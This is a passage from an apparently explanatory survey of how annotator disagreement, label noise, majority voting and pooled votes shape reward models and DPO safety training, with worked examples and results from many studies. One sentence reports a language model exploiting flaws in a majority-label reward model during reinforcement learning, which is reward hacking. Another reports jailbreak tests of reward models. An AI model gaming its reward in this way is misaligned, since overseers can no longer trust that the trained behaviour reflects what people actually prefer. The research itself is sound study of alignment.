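Disagreements over which of two refusals is better are easy to overlook. When someone asked why Latinos are privileged, one answer said Latinos can experience both privilege and oppression, while the other apologised and rejected the premise. A pair like this can lower measured agreement on safety prompts even if every annotator wants the model not to endorse a stereotype.

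The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from personal preferences rather than annotator error, because more than three quarters of it involved matters such as length, technical level or an ambiguous request. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. They inferred the causes from the texts, and almost any two answers differ in length or format, whether or not that caused the disagreement. Three of them coded 50 further pairs from each dataset and agreed only moderately, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. The "errors" in their scheme are mistakes in the AI answers, so it does not record annotator mistakes such as clicking the wrong button.

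The team trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset, once with majority labels and once with every annotator's label as a separate example. The next table gives the average probability that each model assigned to the answer it scored higher, on pairs outside the training data. "Agreed" means that no annotator rejected the majority's choice.

| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
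|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Agreed tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Diverging | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |

On MultiPref, the models favoured one answer as strongly on diverging pairs as on agreed ones. HelpSteer2 shows a small difference in the direction the formula predicts. The size of the gap was no better than guessing at identifying disagreement, as measured by AUROC. A score of 1 would mean that every diverging pair had a smaller gap than every agreed pair, and guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.438 and 0.489, and two larger public reward models tested on MultiPref scored 0.494 and 0.400. Models that predict a spread of rewards for each answer did better.

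With all labels, the models depart further from the formula on agreed pairs than on divisive ones, although Zhang and colleagues present their results as overconfidence on divisive pairs. A probability of 0.66 is reasonable for a MultiPref pair that splits three to one or two to two, but 0.67 is far too low when nobody objected to the majority's choice. These models matched individual annotators' choices only about 65% of the time on MultiPref, so they may have been too weak to tell which pairs people would agree on.

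Small panels make the comparison even less clear. If 90% of the population prefers one answer, four random annotators will disagree 34% of the time. If 75% prefer it, all four will agree 32% of the time. Some of the "diverging" and "agreed" pairs must therefore have similar support in the wider population, which would shrink any difference between the two groups' reward gaps.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) avoided much of this problem by collecting 25 labels per item. It also found that reward models matched human ratings less well when annotators differed in their preferences among answers of similar overall quality. But the study excluded toxic queries and used open-ended ones, such as a request for a metaphor about time, so its result is more about taste than harm.

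AI judges have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues found that a judge using a common prompt picked a winner in 73.8% of diverging MultiPref pairs and 73.1% of agreed ones. On diverging pairs in which one answer complied with a risky request and the other refused, the judge chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. If these verdicts were used as training labels, most would enter the data as clear preferences for complying.

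### Why real gaps depart from the formula

Majority voting is the simplest reason. It hides the original vote share, so the formula applies instead to how often the majority favors each answer across similar pairs. With three annotators per pair and p = 0.75, the majority picks the safer answer 84% of the time, which raises the best-fitting gap from 1.10 to 1.69. With five annotators, the gap rises to 2.16.

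In *How many labelers do you have?*, Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) derived the general rule for simple classifiers: training on majority votes inflates the fitted scale by roughly the square root of the number of labellers. Training on every label keeps the predicted probabilities accurate and makes better use of the data, but majority voting is more robust if the model of how people label is wrong. Their theory assumes that all labellers share one standard and differ only through noise, and a firm moral split violates that assumption.

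The effect also appears in reward models. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on majority labels with models trained on the share of annotators who chose each answer. Training on vote shares produced smaller gaps, as the formula predicts, and usually more accurate probabilities. Accuracy at picking the better answer was mixed. With MultiPref as training data, majority labels did better on one benchmark (75.9% against 71.7%) and worse on another (57.1% against 59.3%). The larger gaps caused problems during reinforcement learning, where the language model soon began to exploit flaws in the majority-label model's scores. Another reward model measured the resulting decline in quality, and no humans confirmed it.

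When a pair has only one label, the observed share is always 0 or 1, so the formula gives an infinite gap. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) illustrates this with three answers whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first two answers a thousand times but compare the first and third only once. The single label has a 27% chance of favouring the third answer, and a model fitted to convergence would then give that answer an infinitely higher reward than the first. Zhu and colleagues connect this to a known weakness of reward models, whose predictions on new data can get worse after a single pass through the training set.

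Real gaps stay finite partly because developers stop training early and partly because the model cannot score each pair separately. It uses one set of parameters to score every answer, so what it learns from answers about hitting dogs affects its scores for answers about hitting cats. Suppose a hundred similar pairs have one label each, and 55 of the labels favour the refusal. If the model cannot distinguish the pairs, the gap that best fits the labels is 0.20 for all of them, even though each pair looks unanimous on its own. In practice, p is the share of safer choices across all the pairs that the model treats as alike.

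This sharing usually helps. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) compares a reward model with a method that estimates each pair separately, in a toy setting where every answer has one true score. The reward model is more accurate with the same number of labels because every comparison involving an answer helps estimate that answer's score. Similarly, labels for well-covered harms could make a reward model more accurate on a similar harm with few labels.

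But sharing can also make the model generalize wrongly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) proves that a reward model that is a simple layer on fixed text features can rank two answers in the opposite order from every annotator. For instance, annotators might dislike curt refusals of harmless requests. If the model has no feature that distinguishes these from curt refusals of dangerous requests, it may score the refusals of dangerous requests too low, even though everyone who saw them approved. High agreement on a pair therefore doesn't guarantee a large reward gap, or even one with the right sign.

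### When a small gap is a mistake

If 90% of people prefer the safer answer but careless labelling shrinks the reward gap from 2.20 to 1.05, the smaller gap is an error that better labels would correct. But a gap of 0.20 is accurate if 55% firmly prefer the safer answer and 45% firmly prefer the other, because it predicts a 55% chance that the next annotator will choose the safer one.

Ordinary preference data cannot show which of these cases applies. An even split could come from annotators who are unsure or from annotators who firmly disagree. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) adds a third possibility, that all the annotators consider the answers tied and pick one only because they have to. The paper proves that no analysis of anonymous two-way labels can distinguish the three.

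Asking the same people again separates lasting disagreement from the rest:

disagreement between two people − one person's disagreement with themselves = lasting disagreement / 2

Lasting disagreement is 0 when everyone has the same tendencies and 1 when the population is firmly and evenly divided. If 60% of votes favour the pet refusal, two random annotators will disagree 48% of the time. If repeat labels show that individuals also contradict themselves 48% of the time, the split is pure uncertainty and lasting disagreement is 0, but if they never contradict themselves, it is 0.96. Detecting hidden ties requires letting annotators choose neither answer. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues needed both repeat labels and a "neither" option to decide reliably whether to treat a split as noise, give different people different answers, or ask for more information. They did not test the method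 on real annotators.

Whether disagreement is random or reflects real differences in preference matters because the remedies conflict. Slocum and colleagues note that exaggerating the majority's view can be useful when disagreement is random, since it works like a majority vote and cancels out mistakes. They suspect that much of the 37% disagreement in Anthropic's data is random. Zhang and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, where they think most disagreement reflects real differences in what people want. Neither team had repeat labels, but the retest results suggest that both are partly right.

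*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* suggests that the assumption of a shared human standard may hold for safety even though it fails for many other goals. The refusals in MultiPref show that it doesn't hold for every safety question. People could still share a standard for severe harms while disagreeing about borderline requests and how a refusal should sound.

Even an accurate gap may be a poor guide to safety, because it reflects the share of annotators who prefer an answer, not how much is at stake. If 99% of annotators prefer the version of a recipe with tidier formatting, the best-fitting gap is 4.60. If 55% reject an answer because they think it could get someone killed, and the rest prefer it because they see no danger, the best-fitting gap is 0.20.

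Asking annotators how strongly they feel only partly solves this problem. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested whether strong preferences from some annotators predicted a held-out annotator's choice in HelpSteer3, a successor to HelpSteer2. Agreement was only 3.65 percentage points higher when the stated preferences were strong than when they were weak. Strength and agreement are thus largely separate, and the standard loss uses only the votes. Developers who want a model to refuse whenever any user would think it should, a policy that Zhang and colleagues mention, would have to build that rule into the labels or the training objective, because a pooled vote of 55% will not produce it.

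## Why training learns easily separated behaviours first

The best-fitting reward gap is where training would end if it ran to completion. Developers often stop after one or two passes through the data, so a model's behaviour also depends on how quickly each gap grows. In *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, Im and Li found that DPO prioritises some behaviours even when every label is correct, learning them faster than others because of how the starting model represents them.

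### Distance between averages

Im and Li used Anthropic's Persona dataset, which has 500 statements that fit each persona and 500 that do not. Each prompt asks the model whether it would say a given statement. The preferred answer is "Yes" for a fitting statement and "No" for the others. Write μ₊ for the average of the model's internal representations of fitting statements and μ₋ for the average over unfitting ones. Then:

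preference distinguishability = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

This is the straight-line distance between the two averages. It compares different prompts rather than two answers to the same prompt. The nearest equivalent in safety training would be the distance between requests a model should refuse and requests it should answer. If a model represents "how do I hit my dog so it behaves" much like "how do I train my dog", that distance is small.

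*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses "distinguishability" differently, to mean how strongly one answer is preferred to the other. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) proves that larger reward margins between answers speed up DPO, a separate result from Im and Li's.

### The first update

Every reward gap is zero when DPO starts, so every example pushes with the same strength. Im and Li analyse the case in which only the model's last layer changes. Fitting statements then push this layer towards "Yes" along their own representations, and unfitting statements push it the opposite way. For one behaviour, the pushes add up to a vector proportional to b = μ₊ − μ₋, whose length is the distinguishability. For m behaviours with equal numbers of examples, the first update is proportional to the average:

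b̄ = (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₘ) / m

The average improvement on behaviour i is proportional to the dot product b̄ · bᵢ, which is large when the vectors are long and point the same way. Im and Li rescale it to define the behaviour's priority level:

Pᵢ = (b̄ · bᵢ) / (‖b̄‖ × length of the longest b)

The denominator is the same for every behaviour in the mix, so it doesn't affect their order. Suppose two behaviours have vectors at right angles, with lengths 3 and 1. Their priority levels are 0.95 and 0.11, and the better separated behaviour, which has the longer vector, gains nine times as much from the first step. The gain here grows with the square of the length because a longer vector makes up more of the update and also responds more to it.

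The amount of data matters too. If one behaviour had ten times as many examples as another, its vector would get ten times the weight in the average.

### What the theorems bound

Im and Li prove three theorems about training on one behaviour. One gives an upper bound on how far the last layer's weights can move, and this bound is proportional to both the distinguishability and the number of steps. The bound alone doesn't show that models learn well-separated behaviours faster, since the weights could move much less than it allows.

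Another theorem shows that if the statements cluster tightly enough around their averages, the boundary between "Yes" and "No" turns towards the ideal direction at a rate at least proportional to the distinguishability. This guarantee holds only for a limited number of early steps. The remaining theorem uses it to establish a minimum accuracy. If a boundary drawn along μ₊ − μ₋ would separate a given share of the statements by a wide enough margin, the trained model classifies at least that share correctly.

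All three results hold with high probability and assume one-word answers and clean labels. The result for mixtures covers only the first update, so the results don't bound how unequal several behaviours become when a model learns them together. They also don't imply that a poorly separated behaviour stays poorly learned.

### Experiments with personas

Im and Li first trained only the last layer of Llama-2-7B on five personas, one at a time. The loss fell fastest for the most distinguishable persona, "subscribes to Buddhism", and slowest for the least distinguishable, "subscribes to average utilitarianism". The pattern persisted when they trained the whole model for one pass through the data, and it also held on held-out statements.

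They then trained pairs of behaviours together. The losses separated clearly for "risk seeking" and "acts like it wants to help humans but does not care about that", whose priority levels were far apart. They fell almost together for "desire to influence world" and "subscribes to Islam", whose levels were close. Mistral-7B gave similar results with other pairs.

The results agree with the theory, but the experiments are a narrow test. Each model had only one pair with a large priority gap and one with a small gap. Personas also differ in ways other than separation, such as how familiar the idea is from pretraining, and the team did not vary separation while keeping the content fixed. The team measured loss on yes-or-no questions, which may be a poor guide to how a model handles a conversation about self-harm.

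Behaviours that were easy to learn were also easy to unlearn. DPO moved the fitting and unfitting statements further apart. When Im and Li then reversed the labels, the tuned model learned the reversed preferences faster than the original model did. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, training on the reversed labels returned the model's preference for the chosen answers to near its original level within 100 steps.

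### Adding annotator error

Annotators enter the picture through the averages. Suppose a behaviour has equal numbers of fitting and unfitting statements, and each label flips with probability f. The statements labelled as fitting are then a mixture:

observed μ₊ = (1 − f)μ₊ + fμ₋

observed μ₋ = (1 − f)μ₋ + fμ₊

Subtracting gives:

observed b = (1 − 2f) × true b

A flip rate of 5% shortens the vector to 90% of its true length, and a flip rate of 37% shortens it to 26%. If two behaviours at right angles have equal true separation and these two flip rates, the first update produces about 3.5 times as much gain on the behaviour with the lower flip rate, measured against the true preferences. This comparison is derived from Im and Li's formula but is not one of their findings, since their 2024 analysis assumes clean labels.

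If the held-out labels contained the same errors, the ratio would appear to be 12 to 1, because the errors would shrink both the update and the measured improvement. A developer who computed priority levels from noisy labels would therefore overestimate the difference.

A flip rate of 37% is high, but it is based on Anthropic's early data, in which the company's researchers agreed with crowdworkers 63% of the time. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers' flip rate would be 37%. If both groups had the same preferences and made mistakes equally often, the rate would be about 25% and the ratio would fall to 1.8 to 1.

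The same arithmetic applies when annotators firmly disagree. If a share p of them prefer the safer answer, 2p − 1 replaces 1 − 2f.

The angle between the behaviours matters as much as the flip rates. In the next table, the separations are equal and the flip rates are fixed at 5% and 37%. Each gain is relative to the gain for a clean behaviour at right angles to the other.

| Angle between the behaviours | Gain at 5% flips | Gain at 37% flips |
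|---|---|---|
| 60° | 1.03 | 0.71 |
| 90° | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| 120° | 0.77 | −0.19 |

When the model's representations of the two behaviours are 60° apart, learning the well-labelled behaviour also improves the poorly labelled one, but at 120° the first training step makes the model worse at the poorly labelled one. A harm with unreliable labels could therefore end up well protected against if the model represents it much like a harm with reliable labels.

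It is unclear which row best describes real harms. In *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, Im and Li (2024) found that statements from different personas were nearly at right angles after removing the component they all shared. They compared the statements themselves, not the difference vectors that set priority. Harm categories may overlap more than personas do, because many call for the same refusal.

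### Whether slow behaviours catch up

Differences between behaviours at the first training step are larger than the differences that last. An example contributes less to the model's update as its reward gap grows, so once the model has learned the behaviour it learns faster, most of the update comes from examples of the slower one.

In the earlier example with lengths 3 and 1, suppose that labels are clean and all statements within a behaviour act alike. When the faster behaviour reaches a gap of 3, the slower one has a gap of about 0.9, so the ratio between the gaps has dropped from nine to one to about three to one. When the faster one reaches 6, the slower one is at about 3.8, which is enough for the model to give the preferred answer a probability of 98%, so poor separation is mainly a problem when training is short.

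Unreliable labels cause a more lasting difference. The best-fitting gap is 2.94 at a flip rate of 5% and 0.53 at 37%, so longer training would not make the two gaps equal.

Training on more behaviours at once slows the learning of all of them. Im and Li trained Llama-2 on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 personas and found that reward gaps grew more slowly as the number rose, both on the training statements and on new ones. This happens because the first update is an average, so each of 16 unrelated behaviours contributes only a sixteenth of it. Their theory for this setting guarantees that the gaps stay within a constant factor of one another early in training, but it assumes that all behaviours are equally separated, so it cannot show how far a poorly separated behaviour would fall behind.

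### Learning from noisy feedback

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, dropped the assumption of clean labels. They prove that early in training, a model can still rank answers correctly on almost all new examples despite random flips, provided that the two groups of examples are tightly clustered and far enough apart, and that the flip rate stays sufficiently below one half. The tolerable flip rate rises with the number of examples. When examples are more scattered, the number needed grows at least as fast as:

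1 / (γ² × (1 − 2f)²)

Here γ measures how tightly the examples cluster, and the expression omits slower-growing terms. Raising the share of flipped labels from 5% to 37% multiplies the requirement by 12, and halving γ multiplies it by four. The requirement depends on f in the same way as the bound by Chowdhury and colleagues, but Im and Li add that the penalty for noisy labels depends on the model's representation. One of their proofs contains the 1 − 2f shrinkage for a single behaviour, but they do not compare two behaviours that share an update.

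The researchers tested the result by flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels for two personas, averaging over ten runs. In Llama-3.1-8B, "Desire to remove safety precautions" was poorly separated, with a distance of 5.1 between its averages. The distance was 18.3 for "Willingness to make acausal trades", meaning bargains between agents that cannot communicate. Accuracy on the well-separated persona held up until the flip rate was high, while accuracy on the other started to decline steadily much sooner. The pattern was the same for DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC.

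If these two personas were at right angles and had perfect labels, the first update would favour the better separated one by about 13 to 1. Annotators would have to flip 46% of that persona's labels before the update favoured both equally. The personas were chosen to contrast, so most pairs would differ less, but the calculation shows that how well the model separates personas can easily outweigh how much annotators agree.

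Separation also depends on the model. For the persona about safety precautions, the distance was 3.3 in the smaller Llama-3.2-3B and 7.2 in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. On both personas, flipped labels harmed the smaller model most and the instruction-tuned one least. The same annotator mistakes could therefore do more harm in one model than in another.

### Evidence from safety training

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) examines behaviour closer to real harms. The researchers took three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters whose built-in safeguards had been removed, and trained them with DPO on pairs in which an AI judge considered the chosen answer safe and the rejected one unsafe. They then counted the harmful answers from all three models combined on three public safety tests. They also tried a staged method, which presents easier pairs first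 and periodically updates the model that DPO uses as its starting point.

| Harm category | Share of training prompts | Harmful answers, standard DPO | Harmful answers, staged method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 27.4% | 7.1% | 1.4% |
| Physical harm | 12.2% | 8.3% | 1.9% |
| Privacy violation | 10.0% | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 21.6% | 2.6% |
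| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1% | 24.2% | 3.8% |
| Fraud and deception | 2.5% | 36.2% | 4.5% |
| Political campaigning | 1.7% | 43.5% | 15.0% |

Safety varied widely across categories even though the filter had removed pairs without a clear safe choice, so uneven safety coverage can arise without contested pairs in the training data. The most obvious alternative cause is the amount of data. Categories with less than 5% of the training prompts had a harmful-answer rate of 29.7%, against 16.5% for the rest. But this cannot explain all the variation, because child sexual abuse had the smallest share in the table and no harmful answers, while illegal activity had one of the largest shares and a rate of 21.6%. The test prompts may also have been harder in some categories.

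The staged method cut the difference between sparse and well-covered categories from 13.2 percentage points to 3.1, but the rate in sparse categories was still about 1.7 times as high, compared with 1.8 times before. Kumar and colleagues scored a pair as easy if the untrained model's answer was closer to the safe answer than to the unsafe one. This measures how safely the model already behaves, not how well it separates two kinds of request, so the result supports Im and Li's account only indirectly. A direct test would measure each harm category's separation before training and check whether it predicted safety afterwards, with the amount of data held equal.

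*N-GLARE* (2025) tracked separation while training models to prefer harmful answers. In about 76% of runs, separation changed before measured safety did, although the two changed almost simultaneously when safety was measured by the rate of unsafe answers. This connects separation with safety within a model, but doesn't show that the model learns better-separated harms first.

A different kind of closeness can make safety training backfire. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied pairs whose two answers have similar representations. The more similar the answers are, the more DPO tends to lower the probability of the chosen one, and the lost probability may go to an answer with the opposite meaning. Training a model to prefer "No" over "Never", for instance, can sharply raise the probability of "Yes". They measure similarity as:

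score = h₊ · h₋ − ‖h₊‖²

Here h₊ and h₋ are the sums of the model's internal representations over the words of the chosen and rejected answers. When the team used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, the model's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with the highest scores prevented this drop more effectively than adding a loss term that directly rewards the chosen answer. Pairs of similar refusals, a common source of disagreement in MultiPref, are plausible candidates for removal.

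## How pooled votes treat a minority that sees a harm

Even with accurate labels, unlimited data and complete training, a pooled preference can favour an answer that badly harms some people. The reward gap depends on how many annotators prefer an answer, so a majority that barely cares can outvote a minority that sees a serious harm.

The reward model cannot correct for this because it has no information about who made each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model, including the annotator's identity and the instructions they were following.

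Their example is a hypothetical company whose chatbot helps students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. The majority gains slightly, while low-income students lose information they need to work out how to afford college.

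### An 80/20 split

Let A be the answer that leaves out the grant and B the answer that includes it. Suppose 80% of annotators mildly favour A, with a utility difference of 1, and A badly harms the other 20%, with a difference of −10. If each person chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, the share choosing A is:

0.8 × σ(1) + 0.2 × σ(−10) = 0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.00005 ≈ 0.58

A wins, with a best-fitting reward gap of 0.34. At β = 0.1, a model that was equally likely to write either answer before training would write A 97% of the time. Yet A is worse than B on average:

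0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2

Making the harm more severe hardly changes the vote:

| Utility difference for the 20% | Share choosing A | Average utility difference |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 64% | +0.6 |
| −4 | 59% | 0 |
| −10 | 58% | −1.2 |
| −100 | 58% | −19.2 |

Once the minority rejects A nearly every time, disliking A more strongly barely changes the vote. If the minority's utility difference is −10, A lowers average utility once the minority exceeds 9% of annotators, but A keeps winning the vote until the minority reaches about 32%. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that people always choose the answer they prefer. Under that assumption, A would get 80% of the votes with a 20% minority, and would keep winning until the minority reached half of the annotators.

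Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, analyse a similar case and derive a more general result. When the differences between answers follow a normal distribution, pooled training weights each person's preferences by how uncertain their choices are, so the people who are surest count least.

### Ranking by Borda count

With only two answers, the pooled reward model favours whichever gets more votes. With more answers, it ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule named after the 18th-century scholar Jean-Charles de Borda. In this setting, an answer's Borda count is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative:

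Borda(y) = average of P(y chosen over z) across the alternatives z

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for unlimited data and a reward model that can give every answer any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* gives a short proof. At the lowest loss, each answer's predicted win rate equals its actual one:

average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) across z = Borda(y)

The left side rises with r(y), so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward. According to the survey, the equation comes from the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results.

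Borda count does not always pick the majority's first choice. Suppose a risky request has three possible answers: full instructions, a cautious partial answer and a refusal. 60% of annotators rank them in that order. The other 40% consider the full instructions harmful and rank the partial answer first, the refusal second and the full instructions last.

| Answer | Against full | Against partial | Against refusal | Borda count |
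|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Partial answer | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The partial answer ranks first under Borda count, even though a majority prefers the full instructions to either alternative. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats this as a known failure of the rule, which can pass over an option that beats every other one head-to-head. But in this case the failure protects the people who see a harm. The social choice survey notes that Borda count tends to favour broadly acceptable answers over polarising ones, and that critics think this rewards blandness.

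The protection is fragile because it depends on which answers developers show annotators. If developers draw pairs at random, the partial answer ranks first only when refusals make up more than 20% of the answers. Below that level, the full instructions rank first, even though the annotators' preferences are the same. If a language model generates many paraphrases of one refusal, they can also change the ranking by raising the share of refusals in the comparisons.

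Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that DPO has the same weakness. To test how often it might matter, they took 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys, estimated how much different political groups favoured each response option, and varied how often each option would appear in comparisons. This changed the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top option for 136. The test used survey questions rather than AI answers, and the estimates relied on an assumed model of choice, so the rate for safety data could be quite different.

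Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If everyone in the 60% group claimed to prefer the refusal to the partial answer, the partial answer's count would fall to 40% and the full instructions would win.

### Compromises that suit nobody

Pooling votes can produce a compromise that everyone can tolerate, but it can also produce one that nobody likes. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) simulates two people comparing coffees served at random temperatures, with no record of who made each choice. One likes iced coffee and the other likes it hot. The trained model serves lukewarm coffee, which neither of them enjoys.

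A simplified version with three temperatures shows why pooling does not rule this out. Lukewarm beats hot when the iced-coffee drinker chooses and beats iced when the hot-coffee drinker chooses, so it wins half of its comparisons. Iced and hot also win half of theirs, so the pooled votes do not show that lukewarm is nobody's favourite.

Dumoulin and colleagues got a similar result with a small language model and two simulated annotators, one who liked short sentences and one who liked long ones. The tuned model often wrote medium-length sentences. When a single simulated annotator who liked both short and long sentences provided the labels, the model learned to write both, which suggests that pooling the two annotators' labels caused the medium-length sentences.

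Something similar can happen when annotators answer different questions. Half of the comparisons in Anthropic's early data are about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, and a reward model trained on both gets no label for which is which. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer.

| Training labels | Jailbreaks where the harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
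|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Combining the labels kept most of the helpfulness but lost much of the protection. Some loss may be acceptable, since the harmlessness-only model recognised helpful answers no better than chance. The test used ready-made answers, so it doesn't show how often a chatbot trained on these rewards would give in to harmful requests. The same team proposes distributional preference learning, which predicts a range of scores for each answer.

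### What anonymous comparisons leave out

Shirali and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably recover average utility from anonymous comparisons, however many there are. For example, A gets 58% of the votes in the 80/20 case, but it would get the same share if every annotator favoured it by 0.34. The data would look the same, even though the average utility difference would be +0.34 instead of −1.2.

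Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much pooling votes can reduce average utility. They put utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that a person chooses between two answers with probability σ(s × utility difference), where a larger s means more consistent choices. If each person makes one comparison and s is 10, no method can guarantee more than about a fifth of the best achievable average utility. RLHF's guarantee is at best about half as good, even without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and it can be far worse with one. These are worst cases, so typical losses should be smaller.

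Knowing that two labels came from the same person helps reveal whether annotators differ. If everyone favoured A by 0.34, a random annotator asked twice would choose A both times in 34% of cases, assuming independent choices. In the 80/20 case, where annotators do differ, the figure rises to 43%, because the people who choose A once are mostly those who would choose it again.

Shirali and colleagues use sets of labels known to come from the same annotator to estimate how widely preferences vary, and they adjust the DPO loss accordingly. The labels in a set can concern different pairs. In a small simulation, the adjustment moved the trained model towards the one that maximises average utility.

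The adjustment is an approximation, though, and can fail when a small group feels very strongly. In the 80/20 case, applying it at the strength the theory suggests would raise the estimated gap from 0.34 to about 0.55, further from the true average of −1.2. The adjustment accounts for how much people differ, but not for the fact that the strongest feelings are all on one side.

With a label from every type of person on every pair, a developer can recover the average exactly, in principle. Surprisingly, the method uses only unanimous panels. Suppose each panel has four people from the majority and one from the minority. Under the Bradley-Terry model:

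P(all choose A) / P(all choose B) = e^(1 + 1 + 1 + 1 − 10) = e^(−6)

Dividing −6 by the five panel members gives −1.2, the correct average. But only about one panel in 190 would be unanimous, so the method discards nearly all the labels. It also relies on the Bradley-Terry model being accurate for rare choices, since the minority member would pick A in only about one of every 22,000 votes.

Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable for a broad class of DPO-like losses when there are more than three types of people. Developers can avoid it by instead training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores. In a test with three simulated types who preferred different lengths, training a reward model only on unanimous labels raised its agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. Ordinary pooling therefore matched the true average on most pairs, but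 this result may not hold for disagreements about harm.

### Majority voting

Pooling every label at least lets the minority shrink the reward gap. Taking a majority vote before training removes even that influence and changes the ranking rule. According to the social choice survey, the reward model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the three-answer example, the full instructions win two contests, the partial answer wins one and the refusal wins none. The partial answer, which ranked first when every label was pooled, therefore falls to second.

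*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studied majority voting in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on nearly half of the posts. In the test set, 42.6% of these disagreements were only between "hate speech" and "offensive". This is a modest concentration, because three labels form only three possible pairs.

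The researchers trained three versions of BERT, a small language model, to classify the posts. The first learned from majority labels, the second learned from the share of annotators who chose each label, and the third predicted individual annotators' labels and averaged the predictions.

| Training method | Accuracy, agreed posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Average confidence when wrong on hate/offensive disputes |
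|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 71.0% |
| Label shares | 80.2% | 57.7% | 64.8% |
| Individual annotators | 82.6% | 54.5% | 49.5% |

The drop in accuracy is weak evidence that majority voting did damage. Any classifier will match a single reference label less often when people disagree about it, and keeping the minority's labels did not narrow the gap. The confidence figures are stronger evidence, because the model trained on majority labels assigned much higher confidence to its mistakes, as one would expect if voting hid the disagreement.

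Muhumuza and colleagues also examined whether the disagreements were just mistakes. Annotators had highlighted the words that justified their labels, and those who disagreed highlighted much the same words as those who agreed. This suggests that they noticed the same content but applied different thresholds when labeling it. The researchers acknowledge, however, that with three annotators per post, a two-to-one split could come from one person misreading the post. They hypothesize that their findings extend to reward models, but they did not test any.

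### The case for pooling

A minority label may be wrong. If everyone preferred A, a flip rate of 20%, roughly the upper estimate from the three-day retest, would leave A with only 80% of the votes. A developer who treated every 20% minority as a harmed group could therefore add protections against harms that don't exist.

Pooling also works well under some conditions. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks answers by average utility if people's deviations from the average are random and follow the same pattern for every answer. Aouad and colleagues show that the majority's choice on each pair matches average utility if those deviations are symmetric, so that strong feelings on each side balance out. Neither condition holds when one answer badly harms a particular group. But *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) uses the Borda theorem to show that if every group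 recognises a harm, pooling preserves their shared ranking.

Limiting the influence of strong feelings can also be a safeguard. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. If a developer maximised average utility and trusted the intensities annotators reported, a group making up 1% of annotators could report a harm of −100 and block an answer that everyone else mildly favoured. Under pooling, the same group has only 1% of the votes.

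Finally, a model that serves everyone needs a rule for settling disagreements. A user's group is often unknown, and Shirali and colleagues suggest that a common standard may be preferable for safety even when the group is known. They favour average utility partly because comparisons reveal only differences in utility, which are enough to compare averages but not to identify who is worst off. A rule that protected the worst-off group would require that information. They still call the choice of rule a social and policy question, and accept that policymakers may want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

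Even a perfect estimate of average utility could misjudge how much harm an answer does. In the Bradley-Terry model, a large utility difference means only that someone chooses very consistently, so a person who always picks the shorter answer would count as much as one who always rejects a dangerous answer.

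## Which kinds of harm annotators agree on least

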